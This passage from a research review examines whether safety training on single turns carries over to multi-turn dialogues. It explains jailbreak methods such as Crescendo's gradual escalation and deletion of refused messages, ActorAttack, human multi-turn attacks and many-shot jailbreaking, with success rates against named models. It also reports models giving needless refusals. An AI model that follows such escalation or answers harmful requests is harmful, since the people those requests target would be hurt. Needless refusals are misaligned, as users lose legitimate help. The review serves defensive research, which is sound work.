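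A rough calculation shows how much of the drop such a rule could produce by itself. It assumes that each turn in a six-turn dialogue is as hard as a single-turn test question and that the results are independent. If every miss deducts at least two points, one miss fails the dialogue, so a model passes with probability p⁶, where p is the share of single-turn questions it passes. If every miss deducts only one point, the model can still pass with one miss but not two, so the probability is p⁶ + 6p⁵(1 − p). The table gives both probabilities for the 7B models next to their actual scores.

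| 7B model | Single-turn safety | Expected in dialogues | Actual in dialogues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 56.21 | 3–18 | 24.66 |
| TIS (single-turn data) | 82.51 | 32–72 | 36.68 |
| SPA-VL (single-turn data) | 77.14 | 21–59 | 37.28 |
| SaFeR-VLM (single-turn data) | 74.48 | 17–52 | 55.19 |
| Multi-turn, supervised | 83.64 | 34–74 | 50.31 |
| Full SaFeR-Steer | 87.89 | 46–84 | 64.89 |

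No model scores below its calculated range in dialogues, and two score above theirs. The ranges are crude, because real turns are neither independent nor equally hard, and many of the dialogues open with harmless questions. But they show that a model's score could fall from 82.51 to 36.68 without the model becoming any less safe as the dialogue goes on.

The untrained model also drops sharply, by 31.6 points at 7B and 35.8 at 3B. Models given supervised training on whole dialogues still drop by 33.3 and 38.2 points. If the drop measured a failure of single-turn training to carry over, it should have been much smaller for these models. The smallest drop in the 7B table, 19.3 points, is for SaFeR-VLM, which uses reinforcement learning on single-turn data to train the model to reason about safety.

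The results for SaFeR-VLM, a single-turn method, also weaken the claim that multi-turn supervision is necessary. At 7B, it scores 55.19 in dialogues, which is more than double the untrained model's score and higher than the 50.31 from supervised training on whole dialogues. At 3B, it scores 32.38, below the 41.61 from supervised training on whole dialogues. Apparently a good single-turn method can make up for the missing turns in the larger model but not in the smaller one, though two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend. The full SaFeR-Steer method outscores SaFeR-VLM at both sizes. At 7B, it also leads by between 6.6 and 9.7 points when the pass mark is looser or stricter.

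### What remains of the comparison

All five versions of the 3B model took the same test under the same rules, so the pass marks cannot explain the results in the first table. Training on multi-turn data did produce a model that scores much better in these dialogues, but it is unclear whether the longer histories were the reason.

The multi-turn data has other advantages. GPT-4o mini rewrote and escalated the user's messages, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the replies, and the researchers kept only dialogues that met strict standards for both safety and helpfulness. If the single-turn replies came from a weaker source, the model would have learned worse refusals from them regardless of dialogue length. The 12,934 supervised dialogues also contain about 80,600 replies, so a single-turn set with the same number of examples would have given the model less than a sixth as many replies to learn from. The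 researchers don't describe how they matched the two sets.

The training dialogues also resemble the test dialogues. Both began as single-turn questions from public datasets, which the same kind of generator expanded into dialogues. A model trained on these dialogues has therefore already seen the style of the test, unlike a model trained on single requests.

The results for this comparison cover only dialogues, and testing both copies on single requests would help explain the gap between them. If the copy trained on single-turn data matched the other on single requests and fell behind only in dialogues, that would suggest the history made the difference. If it was behind on single requests as well, its data was probably just worse. One result hints at this second explanation. At 3B, supervised training on the multi-turn data scores 79.85 on single-turn tests, while the best single-turn method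 in the paper scores 73.53. Longer histories would not easily explain an advantage on questions that have no history.

The researchers measured when failures happen only for the untrained models and the full method. At 3B, the full method cut the share of dialogues with at least one unsafe reply from 82.06% to 32.18%, and the share with an unsafe final reply from 55.65% to 2.55%. So in the trained model most failures occur before the last turn, and many of these dialogues end with a safe reply. The researchers have no comparable measurements for the copies trained on single turns, which the fourth premise is about. They also say that the drop in dialogues reflects both longer conversations and attacks that get stronger as they go on.

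An outside benchmark, SafeMT, gives attack success rates for dialogues of different lengths:

| Turns in the dialogue | Untrained 3B model | Full SaFeR-Steer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25.55% | 6.15% |
| 4 | 41.85% | 16.65% |
| 6 | 38.40% | 17.65% |
| 8 | 33.50% | 20.75% |

Training on whole dialogues helps at every length, but the trained model's failure rate keeps rising up to eight turns, while the untrained model's peaks at four. Training removes about three quarters of the successful attacks at two turns and 38% at eight. A lack of multi-turn examples doesn't explain why longer dialogues are harder for the trained model, since its supervised training dialogues average more than six turns.

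### LongSafety and its shortened version

The closest study to a truncation experiment, *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is older and mostly concerns documents. The researchers built a training set of about 17,000 safety examples averaging 40,900 tokens. In some, a harmful question follows a long, harmless text. In others, a document contains planted harmful statements, or the whole context is harmful. The researchers then made a second version with the same questions and answers but without the long context. Where an example consisted of many dialogues strung together, they kept only the last one.

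This fixes the worst problem with the SaFeR-Steer comparison, because the model learns the same replies in both versions. Huang and colleagues mixed each version half and half with LongAlign, a general dataset of long documents and questions about them, and trained for 1,000 steps of eight examples. Models that learned safety from the short version therefore still practised handling long inputs. The table shows how often they picked the safe response in a long-context test:

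| Safety data used, with LongAlign | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 43.19 | 51.44 |
| HH-RLHF (ordinary short safety data) | 44.70 | 52.26 |
| BeaverTails (ordinary short safety data) | 46.40 | 50.80 |
| LongSafety without its context | 50.40 | 59.06 |
| LongSafety in full | 54.50 | 63.68 |

For Llama, the short version, which left out the context, gave a gain of 7.21 points, or 64% of the 11.31 points from the full version. For Qwen, it gave 7.62 of 12.24 points, or 62%.

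Huang and colleagues emphasize the gain that was lost when the context was removed, and conclude that short safety data plus general long-context training is no substitute for long safety data. The scores fit that conclusion, but the results for HH-RLHF and BeaverTails suggest that the choice of questions matters at least as much as their length. Replacing ordinary short safety data with short examples on the right subjects raised scores by 4.0 to 5.7 points for Llama and 6.8 to 8.3 for Qwen. Restoring the context added another 4.1 points for Llama and 4.6 for Qwen.

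Differences of four or five points are also not far above the noise. The test has about 1,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points if they are independent. Both models moved in the same direction, which makes the differences less likely to be chance. But leaving out LongAlign, the general training data, and training on LongSafety alone lowered Llama's score by 3.9 points to 50.57 and raised Qwen's by 2.8 points to 66.52.

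Surprisingly, long training examples helped more on short safety tests than on long ones. On SALAD-Bench, where attackers' tricks surround short harmful requests, Llama scored 33.70 after training on the full version and 13.80 after training on the short version. Qwen scored 35.66 and 14.74. The benefit was about 20 points on short prompts and less than five on long ones. If fragments failed because they leave a model unprepared for long histories, the gap should have been wider on the long test. Perhaps the full version teaches a model to find the harmful part of a request among a lot of other text, which would help against disguised requests of any length.

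The experiment also provides little evidence about cuts that separate a refusal from its reason. In the examples made from dialogues, Huang and colleagues put 10 to 30 unrelated conversations before a safety dialogue. Removing those conversations shortens the example, but the refusal makes just as much sense without them. In other examples, the answer depends on a document. One task asks which crimes a character in the text has committed, and a model trained without the text would learn to name crimes it hasn't read about. An average over both kinds of example can't show how much each contributed.

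The test also has the model choose among four prepared replies by letter instead of writing its own, and recognising a safe answer is easier than producing one. Only one of the ten test tasks uses a conversation as its context, and that conversation is an invented history of harmful exchanges, a type of attack covered in its own section below. The other nine use texts such as novels, reports and encyclopedia articles. The researchers also limited samples to 32,000 tokens by cutting text from the middle of longer ones. The average sample has 41,900 tokens, so many must have been cut, and some may have lost the statement that the model was supposed to detect.

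*LongSafety* provides some evidence on whether safety training carries over to greater lengths. All six models that Huang and colleagues trained with a 32,000-token limit still beat their untrained versions at a test limit of 128,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was 15 points at every limit. For Llama-3.1-8B, it shrank from 7.4 points to 3.4 at 64,000 tokens and 1.4 at 128,000. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones handle long inputs much better, so the exact figures are out of date.

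### Single-turn data in eight-turn dialogues

Fragment training did better in a more recent comparison than in either of these. In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two 7B models for images and text with their own method, TAD-Align, which uses dialogues averaging four turns. They also trained copies with four older alignment methods, three of which (RLHF-V, Safe RLHF-V and SPA-VL) use single-turn datasets. The attack success rates below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on JailbreakV, which pairs a single request with an image, and on SafeMT dialogues, which have eight turns.

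| Training | JailbreakV (single request) | SafeMT (eight turns) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.29% | 48.92% |
| RLHF-V | 54.33% | 42.55% |
| Safe RLHF-V | 43.84% | 42.15% |
| MM-DPO | 33.79% | 44.75% |
| SPA-VL | 21.46% | 30.90% |
| TAD-Align | 11.87% | 28.06% |

In the eight-turn dialogues, SPA-VL's single-turn data lowered the attack success rate by 18.0 percentage points, which is 86% of TAD-Align's 20.9-point reduction. On single requests, SPA-VL's improvement was only 70% of TAD-Align's. The fourth premise predicts the opposite pattern, with single-turn data close behind on single requests and far behind in dialogues. RLHF-V fits that prediction even less, since it made the model worse on single requests and somewhat better in dialogues.

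The attack success rate doesn't measure whether SPA-VL made replies less helpful or increased needless refusals. In the SafeMT dialogues, GPT-4o rated SPA-VL's replies more helpful than the untrained model's only 33% of the time, against 63% for TAD-Align. On the other base model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, SPA-VL raised the rate of needless refusals in one test from 8.5% to 17.5%, while TAD-Align lowered it slightly. A model that refuses more requests of every kind will also refuse more in turn eight. So the 86% shows that refusing carries over from single turns to dialogues, but it is less clear that the ability to tell when to refuse does.

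Zhu and colleagues take the older methods' results as a sign that single-turn alignment does not generalise reliably, but their own method includes a single-turn stage. They first tried reinforcement learning on the dialogues alone, and the gains were modest and no better than the alternatives, especially in conversation. Reading the failures, they found that the model often recognised a harmful aim and answered anyway. They then put a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning, using about 500 single questions, about 60% of them harmful requests with explained refusals, and the results in dialogues improved. The model apparently learned from fragments how to refuse, and reinforcement learning on dialogues built on that.

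*SaFeR-Steer* reports a similar result but uses a different remedy. Removing the supervised stage lowers the full method's score in dialogues from 55.58 to 24.48, only slightly above the 21.77 from supervised training on single turns, even though the reinforcement learning still runs on whole dialogues. In both projects, training on full histories did little for a model that had not yet learned how to refuse.

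TAD-Align's training may not always have used whole dialogues either. During reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues limited the history before each reply to 1,024 tokens. Four turns with detailed answers can easily exceed that limit, and the training software would have had to cut or drop such histories.

### Evidence that short training carries over

Developers who train models for long inputs have a related problem, because long examples are expensive and short ones are plentiful. Their experience is about ability rather than safety, but it is relevant to the general form of the fourth premise.

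When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, supervised fine-tuning on short examples alone caused significant losses in long-context ability. Meta fixed this by adding long synthetic examples, which made up 0.1% of the mix. Using only short examples in preference training, however, did not harm long-context performance, as long as the supervised model was already good at long tasks. Meta suspected this was because preference training took fewer steps. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a similar result for a family of Chinese models. Their developers started preference training from a model that could handle long contexts, used only samples shorter than 8,192 tokens, and saw no loss in long-context performance.

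These findings show that a model can keep an old skill through a round of training on short examples. Safety training on fragments has to do more, because the model must learn a new behaviour from short examples and apply it at lengths it did not practise. *SoLoPO* (2025) comes closer to this. It proposes preference training that transfers from short texts to long ones, and describes training on short texts as inherently helpful for generalising to greater lengths. *LongReward* (2024) found transfer in the other direction: preference training on long contexts also improved how well models followed short instructions. Mixing short and long preference data combined the benefits of both.

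If the same holds for safety, fragments would do the most damage in the supervised stage, and a small number of long examples there might prevent much of it. No safety experiment in this section tests that. *TRACE* trains only on single turns and tests its method against seven multi-turn attack protocols. This report covers those results later, with the other single-turn methods.

Refusals by AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, also cast doubt on a general decline. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often eight models refuse harmful tasks after a single exchange and over a multi-turn run. The refusal rates differ by 0.063 on average, and four models refuse more in the longer setting while the other four refuse less. The two tests also differ in their prompts and tools, and the researchers do not treat this as a controlled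 comparison. An agent working on a task also does not face a user who keeps rephrasing the request. Still, if long histories always eroded refusals, half of the models would be unlikely to refuse more in the longer setting.

### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

Chunking makes a clean comparison fairly easy to design. Researchers can train one copy of a model on whole long dialogues and another on the same dialogues split into chunks. Both copies learn the same replies and, apart from a few markers, process the same number of tokens. The starting model, the number of passes through the data and the other training settings should also match, so that the only difference is how much history the model sees with each reply.

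Truncation that keeps the start of a dialogue needs another control. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, it leaves only the first eight replies of the earlier 40-turn dialogue. The fair comparison is with a second copy of the model that is given the whole dialogue but trained on only eight replies, spread over all 40 turns. Both copies train on eight replies, each with all the turns before it, but only the second copy trains on late replies.

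A third copy could show whether length or content matters. It would train on the chunks with unrelated, harmless turns in place of the missing ones. Reply 30 would again have 29 turns before it, but none would mention the former partner. If this copy did as well as the one trained on whole dialogues, the model mostly needed practice with long inputs. If it did no better than the copy trained on plain chunks, the missing content was the problem.

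*Safin-1* (2026) describes a language model with a separately trained safety component. Its training data comes close to this last design, with the same safety replies placed after 0, 512 or 2,048 tokens of harmless dialogue. But all three lengths are in one training set, so the result cannot show what each contributed. Training a separate model on each length would show this. The longest history is only about as long as four turns of the 40-turn dialogue.

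The test should use pairs of dialogues that differ in a single early remark. Both dialogues would ask about property records in turn 30, but only one would include the threat in turn 3. The useful score is the refusal rate with the threat minus the rate without it. A model that refuses only when the threat is present, and always does so, scores 1. A model that ignores the threat scores 0, even if it refuses every request. Asking the same question at turns 5, 15 and 30 would show whether the score falls with distance from the threat. The testers would also need to include ordinary harmful requests at the same turns, because a model might fail to use the threat and still refuse those requests as reliably as before.

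No experiment with this design has turned up so far. Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since LongSafety's larger training runs needed 16 GPUs of a type Nvidia introduced in 2020. Suitable dialogues are harder to find. STEER's dialogues stop at ten turns, and the experiment needs conversations several times as long, in which an early remark changes the right answer to a much later message.

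## Gradual escalation across turns

In the dialogue about the former partner, the reason to refuse appears in the early turns. An attacker can also use early turns to make the model more likely to comply. In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves to a harmful request in small steps. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced the best-known version, Crescendo.

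### How Crescendo works

The attacker opens with a general question about the subject, often about its history. In each later message, the attacker asks for a little more and refers to something in the model's last reply, so they rarely have to name the harmful goal. By the end, the model is extending or restyling its own text. If the model refuses a message, the attacker deletes it, which some chat services allow through an edit button, and tries a milder one.

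Deleting the message also removes the refusal from the history, so the model appears to have cooperated throughout when it writes its next reply. The automated version of Crescendo can delete refused messages up to ten times. Against GPT-4, it succeeded every time on a political misinformation task without deleting any, but an extremist manifesto was hard to get without doing so.

Russinovich and colleagues also tested how much each step contributes. They took three messages that led Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, to write a paragraph containing a swear word, then left out some of the messages. They measured compliance as the probability that the reply to the last message would begin with "Sure".

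| Messages in the conversation | Compliance with the last one |
| --- | --- |
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the third names the word | under 1% |

In the successful version, the third message referred to the word without naming it, since the word was already in the model's reply. The attack failed when the third message named the word, even after the same two turns. This is one mild example on an old model, but it shows that both the meaning and the success of a request can depend on earlier turns.

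### Results in 2024 and since

In the original manual tests, the researchers tried ten tasks on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with at most four attempts per task. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of task and model, although a filter on Google's service blocked the finished text in two of them.

In the automated tests, GPT-4 acted as the attacker and made ten attempts at each of 50 harmful tasks, with up to ten rounds per attempt. It succeeded in 56.2% of attempts against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro, both of which are now obsolete. At least one attempt succeeded on 49 of the tasks for GPT-4 and all 50 for Gemini Pro. The best rival method had an average success rate of 40.0% against GPT-4.

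Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran Crescendo on 21 models, using 159 harmful tasks from the HarmBench test set and a controlled budget of messages. Success rates ranged from 21.4% to 87.4%. Some of the results were:

| Model | Crescendo success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 8B | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 49.7% |
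| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% |

More elaborate attacks did not always succeed more often. X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan a strategy before the conversation starts, succeeded on only 3.1% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's message-writing component with components from other attacks, its success rate fell substantially. They suggest that Crescendo does well because it adapts each message to the conversation so far. The rates also depend on the judge. In a separate run on GPT-5, Crescendo's rate fell from 24.1% to 19.0% when three judges had to agree.

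More recently, *CoFiBreak* (2026), an October paper on a rival attack, reports that Crescendo succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on 10.7% of HarmBench tasks with one attempt and 40.9% with ten. The newest models have better defences against at least some attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a search for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work more than 75% of the time in some area of misuse. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding none doesn't rule out successful escalation, because an attacker can adapt to a single conversation without a universal technique.

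Cisco's multi-turn tests, described earlier, included escalation and four other types of attack, such as role play and splitting a request into pieces (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For each type, Cisco found a gap of roughly 80 to 89 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models.

### Intent spread over several messages

Crescendo's messages become more suspicious as the attack goes on, whereas the attacker in ActorAttack, later renamed ActorBreaker, tries to keep every message innocent. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, start from a harmful goal and have a model list "actors" connected with it. These can be people, books, organisations or social movements, including ones that spread the harmful idea or tried to stop it. The attacker picks one actor and asks up to five questions about it, which together lead to the harmful information.

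In ActorAttack, the attacking model can write all its questions in advance by guessing the target model's answers. This worked 72.7% of the time on average across five models from 2024 or earlier, compared with 81.2% when the attacker adjusted its questions to the real answers. ActorAttack therefore depends less on the target's exact words than Crescendo does. Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful text, also gave ActorAttack's messages much lower risk scores than Crescendo's.

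The order of the questions seems to matter more than the number of actors. According to *SoK* (2026), a comparison of multi-turn attacks, the benefit of adding actors levels off, while removing the chain of reasoning that links the questions greatly weakens the attack. The chain gives the final question a context that looks legitimate.

Which attack is stronger depends on how many messages and fresh starts the attacker gets. Ren and colleagues report success rates on GPT-4o of 84.5% for their own method, ActorAttack, and 62.0% for Crescendo, but their attacker could try three actors for each goal. Zhang and colleagues limited both attacks to ten messages with no fresh starts, and required three judges to agree. Under those conditions, ActorAttack succeeded on 19.5% of tasks and Crescendo on 67.3%.

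### How much of the dialogue shows the harm

A fragment can teach a model to refuse an attack only if the fragment contains signs of that attack. The table compares what a model could tell from different parts of the conversation history before it writes the harmful reply.

| Attack or case | Last message alone | Last few turns | Whole dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crescendo | Often just a request to extend or change earlier text | Usually enough, because the model's recent replies contain material close to the goal | Also shows the steady movement towards the goal |
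| ActorAttack | A question that looks ordinary | Part of the chain | The common purpose of the questions |
| Threat in turn 3, question in turn 30 | A question that looks ordinary | Nothing relevant | The threat |

In a Crescendo attack, single-turn training leaves out the cooperative history that makes compliance likely, whereas in the former-partner example it leaves out the reason to refuse. The model therefore never practises refusing after a cooperative history. Training on the last few turns could provide that practice.

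Longer fragments may often be enough because the attacks are short. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 Crescendo conversations of up to eight turns each with four open models. The attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time, and the successful ones took 3.3 turns on average. The eight-turn chunks in the earlier 40-turn example could hold a complete attack, but the two turns TRL keeps by default would be too few for the average one.

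When these attacks succeed, they also seem to do so early. Ozmen and Majumdar's totals imply that about 88% of the successes came in the first five turns. Among attacks that had not yet succeeded, an average of about 17% succeeded on each of those turns. That rate fell to about 8% over turns 6 to 8, probably because attacks on the easier tasks had already succeeded. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a very small test on newer models, attackers succeeded in four of 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, three times in the first round and once in the second.

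Even the first turns of an attack may weakly predict whether it will succeed. Ozmen and Majumdar represented each message as a list of numbers and measured how those numbers changed from one message to the next. Using only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, they predicted whether an attack would succeed with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from two turns were still better than chance, while a safety classifier that read the same text did no better than guessing. Every conversation in the set was an attack, so the experiment doesn't show whether this method can distinguish an attacker from an ordinary user.

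### People against hardened models

The best-known evidence that single-turn defences fail in conversation comes from a study with human testers, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack four versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. Up to three testers could attempt each task independently, with 30 minutes each. A result counted as harmful only if human reviewers and GPT-4o both classified it that way.

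The researchers compared these results with six automated attacks that each used a single message. In the table, the automated attacks count as successful if any of the six worked.

| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | People over several turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0.0% | 70.4% |

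Circuit breakers disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Latent adversarial training also targets that processing, while DERTA trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Cygnet is a proprietary model that uses circuit breakers. Its result against automated attacks comes from its developers' paper, so the two figures in Cygnet's row are not directly comparable. DERTA was already weak against automated attacks, but the other three defenses had looked close to secure.

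People also recovered dangerous biological knowledge from a model that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove such knowledge. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined.

Of the successful HarmBench attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn. But these attacks differed from the automated single-turn attacks in several ways: people carried them out, the attackers could adapt, and more turns gave them more attempts. Li and colleagues did not test people who were limited to one message, but suggest this as future work. The testers also used many tactics besides escalation, including disguised spelling, fictional framing and plain requests. The study clearly shows that a model's success against automated single-turn attacks was a poor guide to its safety in conversation, but gives much less information about why.

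Several testers said that once the model with latent adversarial training had refused, it was very hard to get it to cooperate again. With the circuit-breaker model, one garbled reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, and they had to restart or go back to an earlier point. Refusals earlier in the conversation seem to have protected these models, which would explain why deleting those refusals helps an attacker.

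### What changes inside the model

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) looked for an explanation in the model's internal representations. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers (4,096 in this case) that depends on the text before it. The same sentence can therefore have different representations in different conversations.

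Circuit breakers rely on these representations. Let r be the original model's representation of a harmful reply and r′ the representation in the model being trained. Training reduces

max(0, cos(r, r′))

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. This pushes r′ away from r, and the model tends to produce nonsense when it starts to write similar text. A second term in the loss keeps the representations of harmless text close to the originals. The harmful examples were single requests with their replies, so the defence may not react to harmful text whose representation looks different from these.

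In its developers' tests, the defence let through an average of 3.8% of new single-turn attacks. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks against it on ten harmful tasks, 54.2% succeeded, compared with 64.2% on the ordinary Llama 3 8B. The developers' tests used different tasks and budgets, so the 3.8% and 54.2% figures are only roughly comparable. The automated attacks did about as well as human testers, who succeeded 51.7% of the time against the same kind of defence, so breaking it doesn't require human ingenuity.

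To see how the representations differ, the researchers trained a small classifier, or probe, to use them to tell harmful replies from harmless ones. They used 2,400 single-turn examples of each kind. On examples not used in training, the probe was 99.7% accurate for the ordinary model and 99.9% accurate for the one with circuit breakers.

They then took five successful Crescendo conversations and kept the final harmful reply in each fixed. They gave the model only the last user message before the reply, then the last two turns, and so on back to the start. At each step they measured the share of the reply's tokens that the probe classified as harmful. This share generally fell as they added turns. The sharpest drop usually came with the second turn, although one conversation, about firearms, did not follow this pattern.

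The probe rated the same words as less harmful when more of the conversation came before them. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the harmful content, the share of "harmful" tokens rose sharply. Their explanation is that no message in the conversation has an openly harmful context, so the model's representations stay in a region associated with harmless text and trigger neither refusal nor the circuit breakers.

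The researchers ran two more tests to find out which parts of the history have this effect. In one, they prevented the model from using its earlier replies. This made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations but hardly changed it in others, where the user's messages probably mattered more. In the other test, they put the whole earlier conversation into one long user message. The results were almost the same as with separate turns, and the attack generally still worked.

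### Whether short training data is the cause

The study doesn't show whether circuit breakers fail against Crescendo because their training examples have only one turn, since it never varies the length of the dialogues in the training data. The test with one long message is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because if the number of turns were the problem, combining them into one should have helped the defense. The training data may instead lack harmful replies that follow a long, innocent-looking text, and developers could add such examples without using any dialogues.

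The probe is another source of doubt. It learned from single-turn examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may have picked up some difference between those examples and Crescendo conversations other than harmfulness. Its near-perfect accuracy on single turns doesn't show that it works on conversations.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found what looks like the opposite trend. They studied three models under Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, and measured representations at the end of the user's message instead of in the reply. Harmful conversations became easier to tell from harmless ones as the turns went on, especially when the model had the full history. This may be because later messages are more explicit, but the result still suggests that information about the harm is present in the model, even if it doesn't lead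 to a refusal.

The two studies can both be right, because they measured different parts of the text and trained their probes on different data. Husieva and Alvarez got the best separation from a direction learned on the final turns of multi-turn conversations. Directions learned from single requests, or from requests placed after harmless filler turns, were less reliable. This supports the view that a safety measure needs examples of real escalation, not just added length. The studies disagree on one point, the effect of merging the conversation into one message. Husieva and Alvarez found that this generally made the harm harder to detect, while Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it made almost no difference. Neither study trained a model on dialogues of different lengths, and the newer one is purely correlational.

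Ren and colleagues did vary the training data in a small comparison on Llama 3 8B. Without a defence, ActorAttack succeeded 78.0% of the time. Circuit breakers trained on single-turn data reduced this to 28.0%, and those trained on multi-turn data (SafeMTData, covered later) reduced it to 16.5%. By the measure used for the earlier comparisons, single-turn training achieved 81% of the reduction that multi-turn training did.

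Even the remaining 11.5 points may be due to training on similar attacks rather than to dialogue length. Ren and colleagues built the multi-turn data with ActorAttack, so only one of the two models had trained on the kind of attack used in the test. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the multi-turn data, attacks still succeeded 32.0% of the time, slightly more often than against the model trained with circuit breakers on single turns. In this experiment, the training method mattered at least as much as whether the examples were dialogues.

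## Many-shot attacks and training on short examples

In a many-shot attack, the attacker places invented exchanges, or shots, before a final request. In each shot, an assistant complies with a harmful request. The attacker can vary the number of shots while keeping the final request the same, which makes these attacks better suited to studying the effect of length than gradual escalation, where the requests get worse as the conversation grows. Researchers can train a model on attacks with a few shots and test it on attacks with many to see how far the training carries over.

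*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack. A model without safety training wrote the exchanges, or "shots", which were unrelated to one another and in random order. On Claude 2.0, a 2023 model, the attack failed with five shots but worked consistently with 256, on tasks from insulting the user to producing violent and deceptive content. In one set of tests, the rate of harmful replies was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. In another test, about 128 shots were enough to make all five models, including GPT-4, adopt the answers of a malign personality. All of these models are now obsolete.

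### Why examples can outweigh refusals

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. If the prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next word without being told to. People use this ability all the time, so developers can't simply remove it. A many-shot attack uses it to teach the model to play an assistant that never refuses.

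Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat this as a problem of inference. In a simplified version of their account, the model starts with a small probability ρ that the assistant in the text is one that complies with harmful requests. Each compliant example multiplies the odds by a factor r, which measures how much better the example fits a compliant assistant than a refusing one. After n examples,

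odds of a compliant assistant = rⁿ × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Suppose safety training has reduced the starting odds to one in a million, and each example doubles them (r = 2). Twenty examples bring the odds to about even, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If more training makes the starting odds a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only ten more examples. To stop the attack, training would have to bring r down to 1, so that the examples no longer count as evidence.

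Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction tuning, which includes its safety training. The tuning lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples in the prompt the tuned model also behaved unsafely. In small models that they trained from scratch, light fine-tuning also mainly changed the starting probabilities, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before an unwanted behaviour stopped coming back. Formulas other than their Bayesian one fit the data about as well, so they don't claim that language models are Bayesian.

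In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how two small models internally represented the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 invented exchanges. As exchanges were added, the representation moved gradually from the region where the models place harmful requests to the region for harmless ones. They argue that each exchange acts like a small step of fine-tuning on the same text. The mathematics behind this argument holds only as a first approximation, but the drift resembles the one Bullwinkel and colleagues found as Crescendo conversations grew longer.

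Neither account explains why the order of the examples matters so much. Text close to the reply seems to carry extra weight. Chen and colleagues added a single example of a refusal to attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. It lowered the success rate from 63.5% to 58.0% when placed before the invented exchanges, to 42.5% in the middle, and to 4.2% at the very end, after the real request. If examples simply added up, one refusal could not cancel dozens of compliant exchanges from any position. Anil and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on Claude 2.0 with 205 shots. Refusals at the start of the prompt reduced the success rate from 61% to 54%, while warnings both before and after the attack reduced it to 2%.

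### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the attack gets stronger at a predictable rate:

−E[log P(harmful reply)] = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of invented exchanges, and P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply to the final request. E is an average over many requests and sets of exchanges. The left side measures the model's resistance, which is large when the harmful reply is unlikely and falls towards zero as that reply becomes certain. C sets how strong the resistance is at the start, the exponent α sets how fast it falls as n grows, and K is the resistance that would remain after an unlimited number of exchanges.

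If K is zero, the formula plots as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. C sets the line's height and α its steepness, so the researchers call C the intercept. They interpret it as a measure of zero-shot resistance, meaning resistance to a request with no examples, although the formula is undefined at n = 0.

With K = 0, the number of exchanges that brings the left side down to a chosen level L is

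n = (C / L)^(1/α)

Suppose α is 0.5, C is 8 and L is 1, where an L of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37%. The attacker needs 8² = 64 exchanges. Doubling C to 16 raises this to 16² = 256, so the attack must be four times as long, but it still works. The table gives the probability of the harmful reply for these and two other cases.

| Exchanges | C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 0 | C doubled to 16 | α halved to 0.25 | K raised to 2 |
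| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.35% | 0.25% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
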